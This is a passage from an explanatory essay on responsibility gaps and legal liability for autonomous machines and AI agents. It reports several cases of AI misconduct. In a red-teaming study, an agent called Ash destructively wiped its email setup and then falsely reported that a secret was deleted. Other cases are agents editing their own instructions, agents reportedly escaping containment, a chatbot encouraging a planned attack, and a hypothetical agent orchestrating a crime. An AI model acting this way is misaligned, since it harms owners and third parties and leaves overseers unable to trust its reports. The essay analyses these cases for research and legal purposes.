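She understands responsibility here as accountability, a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Shared expectations create such relationships. Engineers answer to the public partly because their profession has promoted codes of conduct that lead the public to expect them to. The owner of the tower could create a similar relationship by refusing to buy the lift unless the manufacturer names someone who will investigate every long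 wait, explain it and correct the cause.

Johnson also worries that if philosophers write about responsibility gaps as though they were inevitable, people may become comfortable with them and stop looking for designs that keep humans responsible. She thinks there is good reason to keep humans responsible, because it puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

Choosing to hold someone accountable can be unfair, however. Suppose the manufacturer names a junior employee who can't read the lift's records and has no authority to change its software. It would be wrong to blame this employee for the next accident. Johnson's proposal works only if whoever must answer for the machine also has the knowledge and power to do something about it. This restores part of the control requirement, although control over how a company builds and repairs lifts is much easier to obtain than control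 over every movement a lift makes.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems do create responsibility gaps, and asks whether people can close them just by saying so. People can permit someone to enter their house by consenting, and perhaps they can take responsibility in the same way. Kiener rejects the idea that a commander could accept in advance that others may blame and punish her for whatever a weapon does. He defends the milder view that people can make themselves answerable for harm, even after it has happened.

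The building manager could tell the executive, "I'll answer for this." She would then owe him an explanation and probably an apology, even though she had done nothing wrong. Taking responsibility in this way is familiar and often decent, but it depends on somebody being willing, and a manager who cannot find out why the lift behaved as it did could explain little. It also leaves Danaher's retribution gap open, since volunteering to answer for a death does not make a person deserve punishment for it.

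Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of machine. Besides condemning people, we ask for explanations, demand changes and try to prevent a repeat. The executive can complain, the manager can call the manufacturer, and its engineers can correct the lift. If holding someone responsible often means doing these things, the lift poses no great difficulty.

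Matthias could reply that this changes the subject, because correcting a lift doesn't show that anyone was at fault. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces such disagreements to an old dispute about attitudes like resentment and gratitude. One view is that being responsible means being someone whom others can appropriately resent or thank. The other is that resentment is appropriate only because the person is already responsible. Changing our practices could close a responsibility gap on the first view, but might only hide it on the second. Studying the lift more closely wouldn't settle which view is right.

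### What would be bad about a gap?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those he calls responsibility gap pessimists to say more precisely when gaps occur and to explain why anybody should be concerned if they do. He is not convinced by either of the two reasons for concern he considers, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the rules of just conduct in war.

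If nobody is to blame when lifts strand people, manufacturers might become careless. A government can discourage this by requiring tests, fining companies or making them pay for damage, without deciding whether anyone is morally at fault. A careful manufacturer might prefer to pay for rare mistakes and keep selling lifts that save most people time. In that case, the absence of blame does no obvious harm.

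Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that people cannot recognise such gaps without feeling a need to close them. Champagne worries that autonomous robots make decisions as adults do but do not feel as adults do, so they cannot suffer from the bad results of their decisions. A surgeon who makes a careless mistake may feel guilty or lose her reputation or job, and knowing this gives her a reason to be careful. A machine has no such reason, but its maker can have one, depending largely on how people arrange fines, contracts and publicity.

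In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggested that how risk is distributed matters more. We accept that some well-built bridges will fail, and when one does, there may be nobody to blame. People can demand that the risk be low enough and that those exposed to it be treated fairly. For weapons, this means asking whether civilians would face greater risks with the machines than without them, instead of insisting that someone must be to blame for each wrongful death.

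This approach lets us consider whether the lift distributes waiting time fairly, which the search for a culprit misses. In the example with 1,000 passengers, most people gained 20 seconds and ten people lost half an hour. If the quiet floor houses the cleaners and the busy floors house the lawyers, the arrangement looks unfair even before anyone misses a meeting. Compensation might not be enough, since the cleaners could reasonably ask why the lift should keep making them wait. But if the long waits fall on a different floor each day and everyone gains over the year, an occasional delay may be fair.

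In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either a harm is blameless or the appropriate blame is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is a control gap, in which a machine poses more than a morally acceptable level of risk and so lacks control that it ought to have.

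Suppose regulators decide that a learning lift may keep someone waiting for over fifteen minutes on no more than one trip in a million. If tests show that a lift does this on one trip in a thousand, it has a control gap, and engineers can discover this before the lift strands anyone. This is a practical advantage over theories that assign blame after an accident. But somebody must decide what level of risk is acceptable, and people who never use the 34th floor may accept too high a risk of delay for those who do.

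Lightning does blameless harm, yet nobody calls a lightning strike a responsibility gap. Defenders of responsibility gaps therefore can't just answer that calling a harm blameless describes the gap without removing it. The term is supposed to cover cases where blame would be appropriate but nobody is an appropriate person to blame, and it is hard to see how both could be true. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They propose a "duty of moral control" that applies when a machine's actual control differs from the control it should have or imitate.

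The central question is whether harm by an autonomous machine is more like storm damage or more like wrongdoing. As with a storm, nobody may have intended or foreseen the particular event. But the machine selected an action from several alternatives, and a person who selected the same action might deserve blame. Matthias's puzzle is compelling in large part because of this similarity to wrongdoing, which makes it natural to ask whether we could blame the machine.

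### Could the lift itself be to blame?

James Moor's four kinds of ethical agent help answer this question. Formosa and Ryan explain them with everyday examples in *Making Moral Machines*. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose effects matter morally, such as a kettle that can burn someone's hand. An implicit ethical agent is designed to behave acceptably without representing any ethical principle. For example, a cash machine that dispenses the right amount acts consistently with honesty but has no concept of it. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules or values and uses them to choose what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (its thoughts are about something) and free will.

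The lift is an ethical impact agent when it makes people late, and an implicit ethical agent if its doors reopen when they touch somebody. Its designers could also make it an explicit ethical agent by giving it a representation of fairness between floors and having it weigh that against the average waiting time. Formosa and Ryan think that simple explicit ethical agents are already feasible, and give the example of a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, in an unavoidable crash, swerves towards the smaller group.

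An explicit ethical agent does not necessarily deserve blame, because it may be an agent only in the minimal sense that applies even to the ordinary lift. If the fairness program made a mistake, we would want its designers to correct it, but blaming the program for being selfish would be pointless.

Thomas Hellström argued in 2013 that it may become more reasonable to assign responsibility to robots as they become better at learning, because they would respond to praise and blame, and so blame would deter them. The lift's engineers could make long waits rarer by lowering the reward signal that guides its learning whenever someone waits too long. But gardeners also change how a rose bush grows by pruning it, and they don't hold the rose responsible. Johnson objects that Hellström's case rests on people's tendency to treat robots as responsible, which doesn't show that they are.

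She also discusses Peter Asaro's comparison between robots and corporations, which can bear responsibility without being human. The comparison is useful for deciding who pays, but a corporation, unlike a robot, has its own money and directors who can explain what it did and change its policies. The law could require every lift to have an insurance fund, which would compensate the executive, but a meaningful apology would still have to come from a person.

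Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy because they work within fixed objectives, cannot authentically shape how they engage with the world and lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires. They do not rule out future systems that have genuine agency and autonomy. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent must be conscious, so an advanced system with no feelings might count as responsible on some theories but not on others. These possibilities do not help the executive, because no serious theory makes a present-day lift a full moral agent.

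### Does AI leave people with more to answer for?

If machines cannot be responsible, one might conclude that responsibility becomes more concentrated in people as machines do more of the work. Sarma (2026) gives this view some support in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, arguing that language models trained to maximise human approval are instruments, however sophisticated they become, and that treating them as agents is a category error. Her example is a group of lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, after asking the chatbot whether the cases were real and accepting its assurance. In her account, the mistake was theirs, because they treated a text generator as a witness.

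Sarma argues that to count as an agent, a system must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit outweighs them, and to stop immediately when it is about to cross one. She thinks training on a single numerical reward rules out both, because it puts every value on one scale and the system always pursues the highest score.

This argument relies too heavily on how a system arose to conclude what it can do. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but it produced people who refuse to betray their friends, whatever they are offered. A trained model could in principle contain a similar absolute rule if following it earned high rewards during training. Researchers would have to examine current models to find out whether any of them has one.

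Even if Sarma is right that machines aren't responsible for harm, it doesn't follow that some person always is. Matthias claimed that neither the lift nor anybody else was to blame. Concluding that a person is responsible because the machine isn't requires the further premise that somebody is responsible for every harm, which is false of storms and some accidents. The lawyers' case is convincing because they could easily have checked the citations and had a duty to do so.

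Sarma adds that people may become less able to bear the responsibility they still have. Professionals under pressure to meet targets may stop judging a machine's output for themselves and only check it against a list of criteria. Formal responsibility could then become more concentrated while fewer people had the understanding to exercise it. A doctor who must approve sixty computer-written diagnoses an hour would still sign each one, but it would be unfair to treat every signature as a considered opinion.

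### A theorem about shared responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the debate into mathematics. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and ask whether anyone can divide the responsibility for each type of outcome among the members. They require the division to satisfy four axioms:

- **Attributability:** Only members whose actions affected the outcome get a share.
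- **Foreseeability Bound:** A member's share cannot be larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what the member did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** At least one member's share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** The shares add up to 100%.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the proportion of its actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The theorem uses *A*, the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents that take part in feedback loops with people.

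In such a loop, each member reacts to what the others do. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes of the loop depend on everyone's adjustments together, and that no member can foresee these outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the Foreseeability Bound, no member's share of responsibility can then be above 1 − *A*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, so no acceptable division exists when *n*(1 − *A*) < 1, that is, when *A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

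In one example, an imaginary financial firm's smallest loop has three members, so the limit is about 0.667. Its agents have *A* = 0.621, so the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which allows a full division. If *A* rises to 0.7, the shares can total at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, and nobody can take the remaining 10%. However autonomous the AI agents are, if they never react to people's responses, there is no such loop and the theorem does not apply.

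The lift can form a loop with its building manager. She changes its settings after complaints, it learns under the new settings, and its behaviour leads to new complaints. With two members, the limit is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Suppose the lift scores 0.9 on independent action and 0.8 on independent belief. Then *A* = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above the limit. Each share of the responsibility can be at most 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, so the two shares add up to at most 0.56 and leave at least 44% of the responsibility unassigned.

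Non-Vacuity is not needed for the contradiction. Attributability excludes everyone outside the loop, and Completeness requires that the full 100% of responsibility be assigned, but the Foreseeability Bound creates the shortage. This bound is a numerical version of Matthias's claim that people cannot be responsible for what they cannot predict, so anyone who rejects that claim will reject the axiom too.

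There are good reasons to reject the Foreseeability Bound. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way home, and hits one. The axiom would cap the driver's responsibility at 1%. If no one else contributed to the accident, nobody would be responsible for the other 99%, even though no AI or feedback loop was involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that an acceptable division exists below the limit avoids such cases by assuming that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1. Most people would say that someone who knowingly takes a serious risk can be fully responsible if the harm occurs. If that principle replaces the Foreseeability Bound, the impossibility no longer follows.

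The model also leaves out some of the people who matter most. The proof covers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, so the lift's manufacturer gets no share. But the manufacturer chose to minimise the average wait and set no limit on long ones. The model takes the members' ways of behaving as given, so it does not count the decision to build a machine that behaves in a certain way as an action.

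The theorem also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. If only people can be responsible, the shortage is much larger, because the building manager could take at most 28% and at least 72% would belong to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga also describe a hospital loop with one physician and two AI systems, which they count as governable because its *A* of 0.175 is far below the limit. But the physician could take at most 82.5% of the responsibility, and the AI systems would have to take the rest.

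Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the mathematics on 3,000 randomly generated groups, and all of them behaved as the theorem predicted. This shows that their program matches their equations, but they measured no real organisation. The work may be most useful for drawing attention to feedback. A manager who reviews a lift's plan once can explain what she approved, but if she and the lift have been adjusting to each other for months, it may be much harder to say who caused what. Tibebu and Shemtaga also show that their impossibility result no longer holds if people judge causal contribution for the group as a whole instead of for each member.

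### Who is at fault when an agent wipes its own email?

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. For two weeks, twenty researchers looked for weaknesses in AI agents that had their own email accounts, stored memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. One researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to delete an email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After she approved a more drastic step, it wiped its local email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret in the message, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

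Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers whose software framework gave the agent unrestricted use of the computer, or the company that trained the language model. They leave the question open and point out that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach it differently.

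The case seems to have too many candidates for blame, while Matthias's lift has too few. The researcher knew that the email account was not hers and approved the reset. The owner and his colleagues knew that the agent could run almost any command. The framework's developers could have required the owner's permission for irreversible changes, and the model's provider could have tested how the model handles requests from strangers. In an ordinary office, each of them might deserve some criticism. This resembles the problem of many hands in the Therac-25 accidents.

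Nobody did anything very wrong here, since the researchers had agreed to try to break the agents and the loss was mostly a few hours of work. But suppose a stranger had persuaded a small company's agent to wipe the company's customer records, and nobody could find the stranger afterwards. The agent's owner would be the most obvious person to blame, but might reply that the agent was supposed to obey only its owner.

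Shapira and colleagues give that reply some support, arguing that present agents cannot reliably verify whose instructions they are following. The agents could also edit the files containing their own operating instructions, so an owner could not assume that an agent was still following its original instructions. In this respect, Ash resembles the learning lift. But Ash's makers could foresee the general danger, even if not the particular request. If they warned the owner and he still gave the agent control over the company's only copy of its records, he took the risk knowingly. If they did not warn him, he has a reasonable complaint against them.

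## How does the law divide liability as machines become more autonomous?

A company whose AI agent wiped its customer records could sue for its losses before anyone had settled who deserved blame. Courts ask narrower questions than philosophers do, such as whether the defendant was careless or sold a defective product. Most of these questions are much older than computers, but some depend on what the defendant could have foreseen, which is harder to establish when a machine learns or chooses its own steps.

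### Fault, defects and employees

In a negligence claim, the main form of fault liability in English-speaking countries, the injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Defendants are generally liable only for kinds of harm that a reasonable person in their position could have foreseen, although they need not have foreseen the exact event. For Matthias's learning lift, a court would therefore ask whether the maker could have foreseen that some passengers would wait far too long, and the maker probably could have.

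Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they took every care. If one car in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked brake pipe, nobody has to prove that the firm could have known about that car. But foreseeability usually matters when the complaint is about the design. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out two tests that Florida's courts use for design defects. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when people used it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. Courts apply both tests according to what engineers knew when the firm made the product.

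Employers also have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer wasn't careless and didn't foresee the particular wrong. This rule, called vicarious liability, could be a model for autonomous machines, but it doesn't cover them as it stands, because it makes an employer liable for somebody else's wrong and in law a machine can't commit one. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a firm replaced its delivery driver with a robot, someone hit by the robot would have to prove that it was defective or that a person was careless, so the injury can be harder to claim for than if the driver had caused it.

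### One crash in an ordinary car

Lawmakers have gone further in deciding who is liable for automated cars than for any other autonomous machine. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the sustained driving. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the person may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, doesn't need a person to take over within its permitted area or conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

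The levels are engineering categories and don't settle who is liable. The important boundary for lawyers is generally between Levels 2 and 3, because the person is allowed to stop watching at Level 3 and above.

Suppose a man drops his phone while driving and bends down to look for it. His car runs a stop sign at 62 miles per hour and hits a parked vehicle, killing one of the two people beside it and badly injuring the other. In an ordinary car, the man is clearly liable, because he was careless and anyone could have foreseen that somebody might get hurt. He or his insurer pays, and he could also be prosecuted for his driving. The car's maker pays only if the car was defective, for example if the man looked up in time but the brakes failed.

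### The same crash with driver assistance

George McGee crashed his Tesla Model S in this way in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019, but he had switched on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

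The jury put the compensatory damages at about $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share was about $42.6 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. More than four-fifths of what Tesla owed was therefore punishment for its own conduct, even though the jury thought McGee was mainly responsible for the crash. The jury's instruction on gross negligence, quoted by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), described conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, other people's lives, safety or rights.

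The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features. Geofencing would have kept Autopilot from working on that stretch of road, a camera would have checked that McGee was paying attention, and automatic braking would have responded to hazards outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla, replies that none of these was standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. It also argues that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

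These arguments are serious, especially the one about the accelerator, but what buyers expect from a car depends partly on what its maker tells them. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, which is critical of Tesla, reports that McGee believed Autopilot would prevent a crash and attributes this belief to the company's marketing. If a company encourages people to think that a car can drive itself safely, a court that considers consumers' expectations may judge the car by that standard. A maker can then face more liability for a system that only seems autonomous than for one that seems less so.

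In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment. Failing that, they asked it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. This limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

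### The same crash in a self-driving car

Now suppose the man's car has a self-driving system that the government has authorised under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. While the system is on, he is a "user-in-charge", meaning he is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. If the car runs the stop sign, he commits no offence, because the Act gives him immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives.

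A company answers for the driving instead. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe how each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is named on a public register and is likely to be the carmaker or the developer of the driving system. If the car breaks traffic rules, regulators can penalise the company or order it to make changes. A car that travels with nobody in charge also needs a licensed operator, somewhat like a bus company. Passengers in such a car are not responsible for how it behaves.

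The user-in-charge keeps the duties unrelated to steering, speed or watching the road. He has to insure the car, secure its load and make sure children wear seat belts. He must also stay awake in the driving seat and may not use a mobile phone. If he had been texting when the car ran the stop sign, the police could charge him for using the phone but not for running the stop sign.

His immunity has limits. If the car issues a "transition demand", a request that he take over, he is generally liable as any driver would be once the time allowed has run out. He also loses his immunity if he tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. A person who leaves a self-driving car badly parked can still commit a parking offence. To use the immunity in court, he has to prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time. McGee would probably have failed to prove this, because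 he had his foot on the accelerator and was therefore controlling the car.

This makes the car's own records important evidence, and the company usually holds them. According to Electrek, Tesla denied in the Benavides case that certain crash data existed, but an outside researcher recovered the data and the judge sanctioned the company. The British Act creates specific offences for companies that misrepresent or fail to disclose information relevant to safety. The commissions that reviewed the law had found that existing offences, such as fraud and corporate manslaughter, left gaps.

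The criminal immunity does not affect compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The two people beside the parked car would not have to show that anyone was careless or could have foreseen the crash, or that the car was defective. After paying them, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The law firm CMS notes in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that the government will also be able to order companies to remedy loss, damage or even "annoyance" that a breach of the rules causes road users.

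So the victims are better off than in Florida, where the family had to go through a long trial about the car's design. The arrangement offers less to people who want someone punished. A human driver who kills someone may go to prison, while an authorised company usually faces a penalty or an order. The Act also provides for safety inspectors who study serious accidents without assigning blame. This should help prevent further crashes, but it would not satisfy the desire for punishment behind what Danaher calls retribution gaps.

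Most of these rules do not apply yet. The government intends to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to its guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). Ministers cannot authorise any car until they issue a statement of safety principles, and their consultation on a draft ran until September 2026. The draft requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act's permit scheme for passenger services took effect in May 2026 so that companies could begin small pilot schemes.

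Another part deals with the false impression at issue in the Benavides trial. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to sell British customers a car that is not officially recognised as able to drive itself. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that they may still call a feature "autonomous emergency braking" if this does not suggest that the whole car drives itself.

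The Miami jury divided responsibility by percentages after the crash, while the British Act assigns it beforehand and almost entirely to one side. Under the Act, people can know their liability before they set off, which seems fairer to them. But the Act relies on officials to judge correctly which cars no longer need watching.

### Rules for machines that learn

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by autonomy, as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Such a system "may" adapt after deployment, so one that never learns in use can qualify. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The definition would cover a trained model that scores loan applicants, but it probably would not have covered Robodebt's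 averaging formula, despite the harm the formula did.

However, the Act bases its requirements mostly on a system's purpose, not its degree of autonomy. Judging people's creditworthiness counts as a high-risk use even if a clerk signs every decision, while a system that sorts tomatoes without supervision may face almost no obligations. The stricter duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as credit scoring until as late as December 2027.

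The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from January 2027, addresses learning more directly. It covers safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" because they use machine learning. For example, a factory press may have a light barrier that stops it when a hand breaks the beam, and the barrier's maker can often assess the product itself. If the press instead relies on a camera that has learned to recognise hands, and the camera counts as self-evolving, an outside body has to assess it. The wording leaves unclear whether a camera counts as self-evolving if it learned everything before delivery and has not changed since.

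These rules govern what companies may sell, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensating people harmed by defective products. Member states must apply it, in place of a 1985 directive, to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

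This almost directly answers Matthias, because under the directive, deciding to build an unpredictable machine is reason enough to make the company pay. The directive also changes the rules of proof. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software, including updates, that it still controls. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the case is so technical that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove.

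Foreseeability still matters, though, because a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no scientific or technical knowledge available while the product was under its control would have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. It would not compensate the executive who missed a meeting because of the lift, since his loss was purely financial. It would not help the company that lost its customer records either, so the company would have to rely on its contracts or prove that someone was careless.

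A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because there was no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend largely on national law.

In the United States, makers of medical devices normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make significant changes, which is awkward for software that improves as it receives more data. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

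Suppose a program looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. If its FDA-approved plan covers retraining on pictures from a new camera, the maker can retrain it, run the promised tests and release the new version. If the maker wants the program to detect heart disease as well, it has to go back to the FDA. The AI Act similarly allows changes that a provider planned and assessed in advance. In both cases, regulators let the software change but require someone to foresee the limits of the change. This suits a program with one medical purpose, but such a plan would be much harder to write for a general agent, because its users keep finding new things for it to do.

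### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a more radical solution, which was to create a legal status in the long run for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Other options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

Like Asaro's comparison of robots with corporations, the idea is mainly useful for deciding who pays. A person hit by a robot could sue the robot and collect from a fund in its name, without having to find out whether the designer, the owner or the programmer had made a mistake.

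More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They thought that it exaggerated what robots could do, and that no existing form of legal personhood suited robots. They argued that human legal personality comes with human rights, which robots should not have, and that companies have people who represent and direct them. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use robots with legal personality to shield themselves from liability.

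Suppose a robot has a fund of €50,000 and causes an injury that costs €800,000. If the victim can sue only the robot, the victim bears €750,000 of the loss, and the manufacturer has bought protection cheaply. Making the robot a legal person adds little that compulsory insurance would not if the victim can still sue the manufacturer too.

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said it was unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. Some American states, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, have passed laws against granting it.

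Burgess (2026) defends something similar in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that responsibility can easily be extended to AI agents when it becomes impractical to trace a decision to any person. He imagines that people might treat agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. He relies on what he calls the Downstream Principle, that whoever receives a service decides whether to accept it. On this principle, if a language model recommends deleting a file and the agent's software deletes it, the software made the choice, and the agent's owner is ultimately responsible.

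So even on this theory, the claim for now ends up with a person or company. The principle also seems too hard on whoever comes last in the chain. McGee came after Tesla and could have kept his eyes on the road, but the jury still thought Tesla had contributed to the crash. People rely on what their suppliers lead them to believe, and courts usually take this into account.

### AI agents in court

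Air Canada was one of the first companies to blame its own software. Its website's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

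California has since turned that result into a general rule. Under a law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. A negligence claim therefore remains about as hard to prove as before.

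In a case against Workday, an American company whose software screens job applicants, the software's autonomy has had the opposite effect and helped bring in another defendant. Derek Mobley alleges that the software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with many different employers. American discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that the company, not its software, was the employers' agent. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote, because it took part in deciding whom to reject. In May 2025, she let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim. No court has found that the software discriminated.

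Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI company, is about whose permission an AI agent needs. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The judge thought Amazon had good evidence that the agent had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The same question might arise when a human assistant logs in for an employer, but agents do this on a scale that gives a shop a reason to sue.

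Agents can also cause trouble before anyone buys them. Burgess mentions recent incidents in which AI agents reportedly escaped containment and gained unauthorised access. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that the exemption covers an agent that escapes from a closed test, since nobody meant it to act in the outside world. If that is right, the Act may not apply when developers know least about what a new system will do.

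### Crimes that nobody intended

Criminal law is harder to adapt, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user giving an AI agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. The agent hires people through an online odd-job platform, and each does one harmless-looking part without knowing the plan. Neither the workers nor the user intended a crime. The agent planned the crime, but the law does not recognise software as having intentions.

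If a human had made the plan, English law could easily hold them liable, because someone who intentionally encourages or assists a crime can be punished as if they had committed it. A few words of encouragement can be enough. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow in 2021. A chatbot companion had told him that his plan was wise and that he could carry it out. The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable.

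Krook proposes filling the gap with offences that do not require full intent. Users could be guilty if they were reckless or knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards. For risks that are common knowledge, users and hired workers would be strictly liable, so prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public. Krook considers making the AI criminally responsible but finds the idea impractical.

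The proposal for reckless users is the most convincing, since it punishes people for a risk they knew they were taking. Strict liability would close the gap, but it seems harsh because it would convict someone who did nothing wrong, such as a worker who accepted a small fee to carry a parcel and had no reason to suspect anything.

The difference between paying compensation and being punished explains much of how lawmakers have responded so far. An insurer can fairly pay for a crash that it neither caused nor foresaw, because it collected premiums for that purpose. Legislators can therefore deal with most autonomous machines by shifting liability from the driver to an insurer, or from the user to the manufacturer, and they have mostly done so. They treat a machine's ability to learn after delivery as a new problem mainly when they decide which machines companies may sell. But they can't shift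 criminal guilt in the same way, because it depends on a person's own state of mind. If nobody was even reckless, someone may have to compensate the victims of a serious crash even though nobody committed a crime.

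## Can people supervise a system that does most of its work alone?

Most autonomous machines still have somebody whose job is to watch them, such as the operator of a chemical plant or the programmer who starts a coding agent, though Britain's new rules allow a person in an authorised self-driving car to stop watching the road. Psychologists have doubted for more than forty years that these supervisors can reliably notice mistakes and step in. If they could, a machine that acts alone would raise fewer worries about control, and there would usually be somebody to hold responsible when it did harm.

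### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial plants, gave the classic reasons to doubt that people can supervise such a system in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable try to automate the operators' work, but leave them whatever tasks nobody knows how to automate. Usually the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

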